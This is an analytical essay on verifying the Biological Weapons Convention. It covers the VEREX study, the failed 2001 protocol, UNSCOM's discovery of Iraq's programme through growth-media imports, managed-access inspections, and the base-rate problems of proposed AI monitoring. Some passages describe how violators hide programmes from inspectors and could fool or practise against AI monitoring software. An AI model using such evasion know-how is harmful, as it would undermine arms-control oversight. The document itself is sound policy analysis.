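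The BWC does not provide for visits or inspections. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate alleged use of biological weapons if the country concerned lets them in. But the usual worry is that a state is developing or producing such weapons, and as Stiefel and colleagues point out, no international body has a mandate to investigate that allegation.

### Twenty-one measures

In 1991 many BWC members wanted to negotiate inspections, but the United States refused because it thought no international body could verify the treaty. They compromised on a technical study, known as VEREX (for "verification experts"). Government scientists met in Geneva four times in 1992 and 1993 under a Hungarian diplomat, Tibor Tóth. They listed 21 possible measures, ranging from reading scientific journals and buying satellite images to interviewing staff, testing them for past infections and leaving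 instruments permanently in a plant.

The experts judged each measure by six criteria. They asked how much good information it gives, whether it distinguishes banned from permitted work, and whether it can settle doubts about compliance. They also considered the equipment and people it needs, its financial, legal and safety implications, and the harm it might do to research, industry and trade secrets.

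According to the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), satellites had a low chance of detecting a violation, because microbiology has few distinctive outward signs. Samples taken outside a site's fence would usually be poor evidence, with a high risk of false alarms and missed violations. The experts thought it unlikely that any country would declare a banned activity, though failing to declare a facility that others knew about could raise concern. They concluded that no single measure could conclusively distinguish banned work from permitted work. But they also concluded that some measures would strengthen the treaty, and that certain combinations of on-site and off-site measures could give useful information.

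Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the US delegation in the negotiations that followed, dismissed these results as vague and inconclusive. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, saw the study mainly as a placeholder for governments waiting for American policy to change. He has a point, since the experts never estimated how often a measure would catch a violator or raise a false alarm about an innocent laboratory. They examined five combinations to see whether the measures in each improved one another, but set aside the simpler question of how their separate effects add up. That was a pity, because a violator with a 50% chance of passing each of four independent checks has only about a 6% chance of passing all four.

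### The protocol that failed

A special conference in 1994 considered the VEREX findings and set up the BWC Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding agreement. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the group's mandate, which called for measures that were reliable, cheap and unintrusive. In March 2001, after six years of talks, Tóth proposed a compromise text of more than 200 pages.

Tóth's text would have required members to declare certain facilities every year. A new international organisation would have picked some of these at random for "transparency visits", with about two weeks' notice, and the host would largely have decided what the visitors saw. If a declaration looked wrong or seemed to omit a site, other members could have written to the government concerned, then asked for a meeting, and finally sought a "clarification visit". For a serious accusation, they could have requested a facility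 or field investigation.

When the negotiators met again in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported using this text as the basis for agreement. On the third day Ambassador Donald Mahley said the United States could not accept it, even with changes.

His speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), contrasted the protocol with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has had inspectors since 1997. For economic reasons, companies make the main ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants, which are recognisable because the substances are so toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can therefore visit all of them repeatedly, and any undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But the United States alone had thousands of facilities relevant to biological weapons, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The protocol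 would collect declarations from an almost random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those declared. Most visits would be to the countries least likely to be violators, because most biological work is done there.

Mahley also said that visits would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Washington had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and decided that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

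Three British academics, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), answered him point by point within months in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. They argued that the protocol should be compared with the BWC as it stood, which had patchy annual reports, no visits and no way to investigate a facility. They expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of sites. They also noted that the United States had proposed short-notice on-site measures in 1994, and in 1998 had joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations.

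The American position was inconsistent, but that does not show that the visits would have worked. Pearson and his co-authors also replied that the negotiators' mandate had never mentioned uncovering illicit activity. That may be a correct reading of the mandate, but it is a large concession, because a government that fears a secret programme wants to know whether one exists.

Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia had proposed a threshold quantity for each pathogen, below which others would have to presume a facility innocent. At one stage it also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors. Russia and China both opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. A protocol on these terms would have prevented inspectors from investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak or using what Pasechnik said. Ward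 was defending a delegation he had helped to lead, but he cites the working papers for many of these positions. The session ended on 18 August, and according to the Acronym Institute (2001) the delegates could not even agree on a final report.

Experience since then supports part of Mahley's contrast but suggests that chemical inspections are less complete than he implied. Even with chemicals, inspectors are much better at checking what a state has declared than at finding what it has hidden. They have confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared at the outset, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but a joint inquiry by the UN and the treaty's inspectorate found that Syria had used sarin again in April 2017.

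### Iraq's growth media

UN inspectors in Iraq had powers that no treaty is likely to grant. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and longer-range missile programmes, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that it did. UNSCOM's teams could go anywhere, and sanctions would stay in force until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had complied.

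Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. When the first biological team arrived that August, officials admitted to some military research and called it defensive. In the autumn inspectors visited Al Hakam, a remote desert plant that was Iraq's main factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin. Officials said it would make animal feed. The inspectors were suspicious but could not prove otherwise, because fermenters can make either animal feed or biological agents.

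Sales records gave UNSCOM's inspectors their breakthrough. By early 1995 they had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrient mixtures used to grow bacteria, in the late 1980s. Iraqi officials said the media were for diagnosing infections in hospitals. But Iraq's hospitals used only about 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted nearly two centuries, and media spoil within a few years. Much of the media had also come in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small jars. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes, and claimed that the missing media had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them in 1991.

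Stiefel and colleagues note that the import documents were not enough to prove there was a weapons programme. The documents were still very strong evidence of one. Suppose half of states with a programme would make such a purchase, and only one in a thousand states without one would, perhaps through a clerical error. The likelihood ratio is then 500, which would raise even a calm observer's estimate of the probability of a programme from 5% to 96%.

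On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads, and handed over a large cache of documents, only after he defected. So the inspectors had extracted the main admission before the defection, though without it they might have waited much longer for the rest.

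The growth media revealed Iraq's programme because the quantity did not fit the declared purpose, and because foreign companies held records that Iraq could not alter. A more careful violator might make its own media or buy it in small lots. Even with UNSCOM's advantages, the inspectors needed four years to uncover the programme.

UNSCOM found it harder to establish that the programme had ended. Iraq had destroyed its weapons secretly in 1991 and could not document what it had done, so inspectors could not confirm that all of them were gone. But inspections could sometimes test a specific accusation very well. In February 2003 UN inspectors visited the site near Baghdad where the defector Curveball had said that mobile germ factories drove in and out, and they found a wall across the route he had described. This was good evidence against his story, but the invasion began the next month.

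### Visits to Russia, and the return visits

British and American officials had tried a more cooperative method with the Soviet Union. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, their experts toured four laboratories. Their hosts were obstructive, but the experts saw enough, including aerosol test chambers, to conclude that the work was offensive.

A Soviet team paid a return visit that December to several American sites, some of which had belonged to the old US weapons programme. The team included Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who soon emigrated and became known as Ken Alibek. In his 1999 memoir he wrote that the visit convinced him that the Americans had no offensive programme, but that his delegation's official report said the opposite. He had reasons to tell the story this way after changing sides. If his account is accurate, the visit gave him good evidence,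 which Moscow discarded.

In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed on what became the Trilateral Process. Each country could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, starting with Russia's, and its visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings. The US Congress's auditors, the GAO, hoped in *Arms Control* (1993) that the arrangement might show how to overcome the obstacles to verification.

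Western teams visited Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. One site they chose was a plant at Vigo, Indiana, which the US Army had built in the Second World War to make biological weapons and which had later passed to the drug company Pfizer. The choice was reasonable, because a former weapons plant is a good place to look for a programme that has moved into industry. But it meant that a private company had to admit Russian inspectors to settle a dispute about Soviet weapons.

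The process stopped before the next planned step, visits to military sites. The Western governments wanted to see the Russian army laboratories that had been at the centre of the Soviet programme. Russia wanted equivalent access to military sites, including American ones abroad, and the three governments could not agree on rules. By about 1996 the talks had petered out, and no Western team had entered the army laboratories.

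Russia's refusal was some evidence that it was hiding something, though few armies would willingly show secret laboratories to recent enemies, whatever went on in them. Russia opened the sites it was most willing to show, so clean results there could provide little evidence about the others.

### Protecting secrets: trial visits and managed access

Pfizer's experience raises the question of whether outsiders can inspect a plant without learning its secrets. Three governments tested this while the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts (VEREX) was meeting. Canada and the Netherlands jointly inspected a large vaccine facility, and Britain ran a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical company's pilot plant. They reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial confidentiality. The group still thought that its members would need to do more work on trade secrets before they could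 all agree.

These results are encouraging, although the governments were reporting on their own trials. Because all the hosts were innocent, the trials could show how often an innocent site satisfies visitors while keeping its secrets, but not how often a guilty site would do the same. To measure that, organisers would have to let one team hide an unauthorised project in a working laboratory and send another team to look for it.

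The usual way to protect secrets is managed access, rules that let the host cover or withhold some things as long as it still helps the inspectors answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has such rules for challenge inspections. An inspection of state B's secret centre might go like this.

1. The inspectors state their question: has anyone here grown a dangerous virus that B has not declared? B's officials hand over a site plan and mark what they want to protect, such as a new process in the vaccine factory and a room used for biodefence.
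2. Staff lock away unrelated papers, switch off screens and drape a cloth over a proprietary bioreactor. They leave its pipes and overall size visible, so that the inspectors can still estimate how much it could produce.
3. B will not open all 40 freezers, so the inspectors choose some at random. If four contain hidden virus, opening four gives the inspectors a 36% chance of finding at least one of them, and opening ten gives them 70%.
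4. The inspectors swab places that are hard to clean, such as ventilation grates and the insides of centrifuges, and test the swabs on site while B's staff watch.
5. They compare purchases, animal records and waste records with the declared work, and ask staff about anything that does not fit.
6. If B keeps them out of the biodefence room, it has to offer something else, perhaps a look from the doorway or entry for a single inspector. The final report records what B refused and what it offered instead.

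The choice of test in step 4 affects both what inspectors can find and how much else they learn. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) detects only genetic sequences that the inspectors have specified beforehand. It can show whether a listed virus is present while revealing little else, but it could easily miss an engineered virus that nobody had thought to list. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it might find that virus, but it might also reveal every proprietary strain in the building. One compromise would be to sequence everything on B's premises and have software show the inspectors only what does not match B's declared list. B would then have to trust the software with its strains, and the inspectors would have to trust it not to miss anything.

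Suppose, again with invented numbers, that swabs expose 60% of violators and wrongly incriminate 5% of innocent sites. If the centre passes, state A's estimate falls from 7.3% to about 3.2%, still above the 2% at which A would relax. Suppose also that a check of the records exposes half of violators and casts doubt on 10% of innocent sites. If the centre passes that too, A's estimate falls to about 1.8%, just below the threshold. This assumes that the two checks are independent, which is doubtful, since a violator careful enough to clean its ventilation has probably removed incriminating evidence from its records.

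### The claim that nobody can verify the treaty

Many American officials have held that no system of inspections can verify the BWC. Ward gives perhaps the clearest version of this argument, which starts with how little agent a violator needs. A few kilograms could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and a violator could make that much in a single room. This is plausible for a small covert programme, but an army would need more than one room for the testing and training that Cross and Carus describe.

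The next premise is that nearly all the equipment is dual use and available almost everywhere. Iraq's Al Hakam plant supports this, because inspectors could not prove its purpose by looking at it. But Iraq's growth media show that a legitimate item can be incriminating when a state has far more of it than legitimate uses could explain.

Mahley's main concern, the number of relevant sites, is a strong objection to relying on routine visits. It matters less for challenge inspections, because inspectors can go straight to a site that intelligence has identified. But the state requesting the inspection has to trust its intelligence enough to make an accusation, and to risk the inspectors finding nothing because they arrived too late or went to the wrong building.

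Ward also argues that a violator no longer needs a stockpile. It could keep starter cultures, take over a legitimate factory when it wanted weapons, and grow substantial quantities within days. Until then, inspectors might find very little. Better sequencing lets them identify organisms from traces that earlier methods would have missed, but a trace of a pathogen does not show what anyone meant to do with it.

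Together, the premises make a good case that a clean inspection cannot prove innocence, but inspections may still be useful as a deterrent. According to Ward, the Clinton administration agreed that the treaty was hard to verify but thought that more openness could deter violations. A violator who expects inspectors has to keep its weapons work away from declared sites, buy supplies in small lots, invent consistent records and rehearse its staff. All this takes time and money, and it increases the number of people who might defect.

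Inspections could also help state A by deterring programmes. If the prospect of inspections deterred half of the states that would otherwise have had programmes, A's estimate of the chance that B has one would fall from 7.3% to about 3.8% before anyone visited. A would then need evidence only about twice as likely to come from an innocent state as from a violator, rather than four times as likely, and even a mediocre inspection might provide that.

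The deterrent effect of repeated inspections can be overstated. If each annual inspection had a 10% chance of exposing a violator, the chance of exposure over ten years would be 65%, but only if each inspection were independent of the others. A violator who has fooled inspectors once will probably use the same method again, and routine inspections will never reach a site that inspectors do not know about.

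Being caught must also have consequences. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane built a strategy around this in a 2023 article in the journal *Health Security*. They wanted to influence states' intentions, since the means to make biological weapons will become ever easier to acquire. The strategy combines more transparency about biological research, a better ability to trace an attack to its source, and real penalties for those responsible. The penalties are probably the weak part, because a future violator would know that the Soviet Union and then Russia faced very few consequences for the largest violation in the treaty's history.

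### What the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes

Stiefel and colleagues aim for something between the annual reports and an inspectorate, rather than full verification. They call on BWC members to repeat the VEREX study with modern methods.

Their most practical proposal is a series of pilot visits. Non-governmental organisations would work with companies and universities to test a standard way of collecting samples and data, and to find out which information is necessary and sufficient to understand what a laboratory does. Standardisation matters because the existing voluntary peer reviews are hard to compare. Forty-three states have taken part in six of them, and each time the host decided what the review covered and who could see the results. Pilot visits would also show how often innocent laboratories produce odd results. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often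 violators produce them, which the visits, like the trials of the 1990s, would not measure unless somebody played the violator.

Stiefel and colleagues want governments to agree, before the visits begin, on a "threat model", a description of the programmes that inspectors should look for. Some experts they consulted worried that publishing the model would teach violators what to avoid. This worry is reasonable for detailed indicators, but less so for broad signs that any competent violator already knows.

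Another proposal is a joint assessment of compliance, modelled on the World Health Organization's reviews of how well countries can handle epidemics. A government would assess itself, and outside experts would then evaluate it. The assessors would examine whether the state has the laws, plans and institutions to prevent biological weapons work on its territory, as Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires. A government could have all of these while running a secret weapons programme, so the assessment would not show whether the government itself complies with the treaty. It could still reassure neighbours who worry about lax control of laboratories.

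The most ambitious proposal is a permanent organisation that could visit high-security laboratories and monitor compliance. The chemical weapons inspectorate is more than 100 times the size of the BWC's secretariat, which has four staff and a budget of about $2.1 million. Stiefel and colleagues would first raise the budget to $10 million and make the secretariat permanent, since members now must renew its mandate every five years. An organisation with a permanent staff could learn from one visit to the next, as UNSCOM did. But it could visit only where members had agreed to let it in, and they have been unable to agree on that since 2001.

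### What an inspector could learn about AI work

An inspector can estimate how much computing B's centre can do from the machines and electricity supply in its computing hall, but she can't tell from them what it computes. She learns more from the digital records that Stiefel and colleagues recommend examining, such as versions of datasets, log files and requests to AI services outside the building. These records may show which viruses the centre's design tool trained on and what people asked it to do. Software could help her sort through them.

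An inspector who sees everything at a research centre may still be unable to tell what the work is for. Vaccine designers and weapon designers both want to know which mutations would let a virus escape immunity. If a centre that claims to study only vaccines repeatedly worked on making a virus spread better through air, inspectors would have reason to question it, but much of the other work would fit either purpose.

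Digital evidence is also easy to hide. A violator can delete files before the inspectors arrive, or keep the sensitive version of a model on a few drives in another city, so finding no suspicious model in the hall should reassure A very little. An outside company's records are better evidence, for the same reason that the suppliers' records were better than Iraq's own. But they help only if B uses an outside service and the company is independent of B's government.

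The inspector probably has the best chance of detecting a violation where the centre makes what its AI tool designed. Suppose the logs show that the tool proposed 500 proteins and the centre selected 60 for its robots to make. She can compare those 60 with the DNA the centre ordered, the chemicals its robots used and a random selection of tubes from the freezers. If the centre ordered DNA for 90, she can ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as failed experiments that staff had to repeat, and she can check it against the robots' records. A violator would have to falsify all of these records consistently or do the laboratory work somewhere else.

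Managed access would need some changes, because a visitor could copy a model or its training data in seconds. B could reasonably insist that everything stay on its own machines and that its staff run the searches the inspectors ask for. The inspectors would then need to check that B had given them the real files, perhaps by sealing a copy on arrival and repeating a few searches on it later. They would also need to be careful about what they put in their report, since a list of dangerous designs could help whoever read it.

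## Using AI to monitor compliance

Software can search scientific papers, satellite images and genetic databases without the government permission an inspector needs to enter a laboratory. This is a large part of its appeal for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), whose members have never agreed on inspections. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

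The proposal was a surprise, because the United States had resisted plans for verification ever since it rejected the protocol in 2001. Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on biological weapons. He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, pointed out that he gave no details of the new system. The White House did not publish a plan afterwards. At the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, the United States encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

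American officials said more on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event during the BWC's annual meeting in Geneva. Their flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), promised to discuss what AI is and how it could help against biological weapons. Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher who has taken part in BWC meetings for 29 years, describes the event in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, who suggested that AI could:

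- improve the annual CBM reports;
- help governments collect the information for these reports and fill in the forms;
- flag potentially problematic research;
- support national work, such as monitoring supply chains, detecting an incident early and tracing its source;
- improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

DiNanno discussed verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking and did not mention AI. Someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how developers would prepare AI for verification and make sure it worked. The panel avoided the questions. Zanders concluded that Trump had no concrete system in mind.

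DiNanno's presence partly answers this criticism. CBW Events thought it showed how much political attention the idea was getting, and Zanders himself could recall only three earlier visits by American officials of that rank. A vague proposal can also acquire details later, but this one had acquired few by the following August. The only working paper before the Working Group's session that month was an Iranian one about attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). DiNanno's list is also weak as a plan for verification, because most of it would help governments that already want to comply, and a government with a secret programme is unlikely to use these tools to expose itself.

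Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant". The plan had no details, so praising it committed Russia to very little, and in December Russia blocked the agenda of the meeting at which DiNanno was speaking. Independent specialists were interested but cautious. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, which Emma Ohlson of Pace University read to the disarmament committee, Lentzos (2025) wrote that AI could find patterns in research and help analyse open sources, but could not replace political will or, where necessary, visits. She wanted members to decide what verification was for before choosing the tools.

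### What the system could examine

Neither Trump nor DiNanno said how AI monitoring would work. The obvious sources of evidence are written records, genetic sequences, satellite images and the annual reports. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) calls proposals to detect weapons programmes with AI "largely untested", so the most useful trials come from related problems.

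Papers, patents, job advertisements and public tenders are the easiest sources to search. Software can translate them, identify the people, organisms and equipment they mention, and link records about the same laboratory. It can then compare that laboratory with similar ones and send anything unusual to an analyst, along with the original documents. For example, it might flag a civilian vaccine institute that starts recruiting staff with military clearances.

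Missing publications can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but he was watching one small field that he knew well. An AI system that monitored thousands of fields would find many gaps in publication, most of them because a grant had ended or a scientist had joined a company.

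In 2023, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, combined machine learning with expert review to map published research that changes what pathogens can do. Their work shows that software can organise a very large literature. It does not give a detection rate for secret programmes, because nobody has a complete list of secret laboratories to check the results against.

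Procurement records may be better evidence, as Iraq's purchases of growth media showed, but inspectors got those records from suppliers, not from a public database. Today export-control authorities hold many such records. Smith and colleagues report that governments are discussing AI tools for classifying goods and screening buyers, though authorities and companies often don't share what they learn from them.

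Genetic monitoring software compares DNA from a sample or a published sequence with that of natural relatives and looks for stretches that do not belong. One such program, GUARDIAN, combines several methods because no single one is likely to catch everything. In 2024 Aaron Adler and colleagues reported a blinded test in which it detected inserted sequences in 13 kinds of organism, with few false alarms and without an expert reviewing the results. The test is weaker evidence that GUARDIAN can detect changes other than insertions.

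Other programs try to identify the laboratory that designed a sequence. Ethan Alley and colleagues (2020) trained a model to distinguish between more than 1,300 laboratories, and it named the right one 70% of the time. The best entries in a later public competition did about ten percentage points better. In June 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American policymakers, called for more investment in tracing biological attacks (*AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*). But these models learned from designs that scientists had openly shared, and a secret laboratory would leave few examples to learn from.

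Even a perfect detector of genetic engineering would not reliably identify weapons, because vaccine researchers routinely engineer microbes and a weapon can use a natural strain. In 2016 Jason Sahl, Paul Keim and colleagues published a genome of the anthrax that killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They had recovered it from preserved tissue and found no sign of genetic engineering. The detector would have missed this strain, which escaped from a Soviet weapons plant. Its result would also have come too late, because outsiders usually get a sample only after people fall ill.

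Satellite images can reveal new buildings, security fences and large ventilation systems. In a 2017 test at the University of Missouri, a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) helped analysts search part of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. They finished in 42 minutes, compared with about 60 hours without the network, and were right about 90% of the time either way. Biological laboratories lack the standard layout that makes missile sites easy to see from above, which is why the VEREX experts thought satellites had little chance of detecting a violation.

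Satellites are more useful for watching a site that is already under suspicion. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published images of Sergiev Posad, one of the Russian army sites that Western teams never managed to enter in the 1990s. The images showed construction of about ten new buildings, several with features of high-containment laboratories. Russia says its work there is defensive, and the images did little to settle what the buildings are for.

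Comparing the annual reports with open sources is the least ambitious of these ideas and probably the most practical. Software could translate every report, compare it with the previous year's, and list laboratories that appear in scientific papers but not in the reports. According to Smith and colleagues, nobody has yet used AI for BWC reporting. They suggest that a government could also use AI to check its own report for inconsistencies before submitting it.

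These comparisons can only be as good as the forms. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, and King's College London tested the forms on paper, using a method from nuclear inspection. They set out hypothetical routes to a biological weapon, from obtaining an agent to weaponising it, listed what an outsider might observe at each step, and checked which measures would detect those signs. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that they found practical gaps in the CBMs. Software cannot fill these gaps, because a government does not contradict itself by omitting information that the forms don't require.

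### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a system monitors 10,000 facilities, 5 of which are illicit. It detects 95% of the illicit facilities and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. On average, it flags 4.75 illicit facilities (0.95 × 5) and about 100 innocent ones (0.01 × 9,995), so a flagged facility has roughly a 4.5% chance of being illicit.

An alarm is still strong evidence. It is 95 times as likely at an illicit facility as at a legitimate one (0.95 / 0.01), so it raises the chance that a facility is illicit from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 22. Most alarms are false only because illicit facilities are so rare.

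The same system would be much better at providing reassurance. If it does not flag a facility, the odds that the facility is violating the rules fall by a factor of about 20. If state A's 7.3% suspicion concerned a single research centre in state B, and the system did not flag that centre, A's estimate would fall to about 0.4%, far below the 2% at which A would relax. But this depends on the 95% detection rate. If the system missed more than about a quarter of violators, the absence of a flag could no longer bring A's estimate below 2%.

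Its designers could make the system more cautious by raising the threshold for an alarm. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%. The system would then flag 3 illicit facilities and about 10 innocent ones, a far more manageable list. But if it did not flag B's centre, A's estimate would fall only to about 3%. Designers would therefore choose a higher threshold to avoid false accusations than to reassure A.

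Developers could estimate the false alarm rate by running the system on laboratories they know well. They have much less data for estimating the detection rate. Carus counted only 23 confirmed or probable biological weapons programmes since 1915, and most of them left few digital records.

Anomaly detection is one way to deal with the shortage of examples, because the model only has to learn what normal activity looks like. VERIBIO, a project at two universities in Hamburg, is trying this for factories that grow bacteria. Its model checks whether a strain's "fingerprint" differs from what the researchers expect. A difference could mean that someone has replaced the strain with one that makes a harmful agent. The project aims to do this while protecting the factory's confidential details. The work is at an early stage, and UNIDIR gives no error rates for it. Anomaly detection can also flag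 innocent changes, such as an improvement to the manufacturing process.

Governments usually worry about countries rather than individual facilities, and the calculation for a country depends on how many facilities it has. The table uses the original error rates and is based on the assumptions that errors at different facilities are independent and that a guilty country has one illicit facility.

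| Facilities in the country | Chance of at least one alarm if innocent | Chance of at least one alarm if guilty | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 95% | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 98% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99% | 1.05 |

An alarm somewhere in a small country with few facilities is fairly strong evidence of a violation, but it is almost worthless in a country with 300 facilities, where the system would nearly always flag something even if the country were complying. The countries that worry each other most tend to have large research sectors. An official who hears that AI has flagged a site in such a country might easily assume that the alarm is 95 times as likely if the country is violating as if it is complying, when an alarm somewhere in the country is about equally likely either way.

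### After an alarm

Doctors handle the same problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. Suppose analysts examine all 105 flagged facilities by an independent method that keeps 90% of the illicit ones on the list and clears 90% of the innocent ones. About 14 would remain, 4 of them illicit. A second check of the same quality would leave about 5, nearly 4 of them illicit, and an accusation would then be reasonable.

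Analysts could do the first check remotely, using purchasing records or better satellite images. The second would probably require visiting the site or questioning its staff, and BWC members have no agreed way to arrange that. Without a visit or interviews, a suspicious government would still have 14 sites, each with about a 30% chance of being illicit. It could ask the governments concerned, but a denial would be no more reliable than Gorbachev's denials of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

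In this situation the system could easily make the security dilemma worse. State A hedges when it thinks a programme is more than 2% likely, and each facility on the original list has a 4.5% chance of being part of one. If A treated every alarm separately, it would have grounds to hedge against all 105 facilities, though about 100 are innocent. Once a list leaked, officials who already distrusted a country would have an official-looking reason to say so. Requiring analysts to complete the first check before telling ministers would help, but a government in a crisis might not wait.

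More monitoring can make activity appear to increase when it hasn't. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts thought truck movements were increasing at sites they associated with chemical weapons. The Silberman-Robb commission later found that the increase may have come from satellites photographing those sites more often. An AI system that searches ten times as many documents this year as last year could create the same false impression. To avoid this, analysts need to know how much the system searched as well as what it found.

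Open countries would suffer most from false alarms, because they publish the most for software to search. Their governments might respond by publishing less. Adjusting for how much each country publishes would make comparisons fairer, but a violator that normally publishes little could then escape notice. This problem has no complete solution, which is one reason to use the software mainly to find questions to ask each country, and to judge the country partly on how well it answers them.

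### Deceiving the system, and trusting it

The detection rate could also fall once violators knew about the system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Defense University, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that AI which finds anomalies can also help a violator remove or disguise them. Someone could try to make a deliberate outbreak look natural, or feed false data into public health systems to hide where it began. False data could also raise the alarm about an outbreak that never happened or make an innocent rival look guilty.

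DiEuliis and colleagues describe possibilities, not a reported case or experiment. Their general point is still convincing, because governments were deceiving inspectors long before AI. An adversary can also practise against a copy of the monitoring software, which it cannot do with a team of inspectors.

Some evidence, such as a foreign supplier's invoices or another country's hospital data, is outside the violator's control. DiEuliis and colleagues recommend combining many kinds of intelligence for this reason. They also recommend exercises in which teams play the violator and attack the monitoring system. These would at last give developers some measure of how often it fails, though they would underestimate the failure rate if real violators were cleverer than the teams.

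Building a system "that everyone can trust", in Trump's phrase, is harder. DiEuliis and colleagues expect some states to resist AI monitoring because they fear espionage, want to control their own data or cannot see how the software reaches its results. If the United States trained the system, China and Russia would suspect that the Americans had biased it against them. They would have some grounds for distrust even if the developers were scrupulous, since a model trained mainly on English-language science would be less reliable at judging what is normal in China.

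Publishing the model would let an accused government examine it and repeat the analysis, but it would also let a violator test its cover story in advance. If the model were kept secret, an innocent government could not show where an alarm went wrong. The choice is easier for programs that compare public documents, because anyone can check whether a paper mentions a laboratory that is missing from a form without knowing how the software found the discrepancy. When the software flags a satellite image or an unusual pattern of purchases, the accused government may have only the model's score to dispute.

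As a compromise, experts from several countries could inspect the model in confidence. Before using it, the operators could publish its hash, a short value that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the system later flagged a country as non-compliant, the experts could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the model to produce that result. Smith and colleagues discuss similar techniques for protecting official records. The hash would not show that the model was fair in the first place, so the experts would still need to test it on laboratories from many countries, including their own.

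Someone also has to run the system and answer for its mistakes. The BWC's secretariat is the natural candidate because it works for every member, but it would need many more staff and a new mandate. If each state ran its own system instead, none would have to trust a foreign operator, but the systems' results would differ and each government would presumably believe its own.

### The political opening

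Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks specialists have focused too much on these technical objections, though he accepts most of them. No expert he knows of expects AI to verify the treaty on its own, and some doubt that true verification is possible. But a president sceptical of international institutions had unexpectedly offered to strengthen one, and Fluegel wanted BWC members to act on the offer before the president lost interest.

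Fluegel proposed appealing to Trump's ambitions for American AI and his view of himself as a dealmaker. The United States could supply AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for preparing their CBMs. This would give American technology a prominent new market and count as the peaceful cooperation that developing countries have long demanded under Article X of the treaty. Fluegel thought early talks need not be very concrete, since a renewed American commitment would be an achievement in itself. But he warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already fading.

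The evidence since then mostly supports his warning. The United States did not submit a paper on the idea to the Working Group that month, and in August 2026 its delegates were questioning whether verification measures should be legally binding. High-level attention is useful only if officials turn it into a budget, a negotiating position or a trial, and the Geneva event produced no sign of any of these.

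His suggestion about the CBMs is still worth pursuing. As the earlier example showed, a mismatch between a report and outside evidence is more informative when honest governments make few clerical errors, so software that caught such errors before a government submitted its report would help. A violator could use the same software to correct errors in a false report, but other people's records could still contradict it.

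Recipients might distrust an American tool that reads unpublished information about their laboratories. The supplier could reduce this fear by letting each government run the software offline on its own computers. A trial with a few volunteer countries would be cheap and could start before members reach any agreement on verification. To find out whether the software helped, the organisers would need to count the errors in each country's reports from before and after it started using the software.

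## What states could disclose about the biological capabilities of AI models

A government worried about a rival's AI model wants to know what the model can do in biology, who can use it without its safeguards, and what the rival intends to do with it. Software that searches public records is poorly suited to finding this out, and the CBM forms don't cover it. The rival could disclose some of this information itself, and AI companies already publish a good deal about what their models can do.

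Capability is the easiest of these to disclose. State B can test a model on a set of tasks and report the scores, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests.

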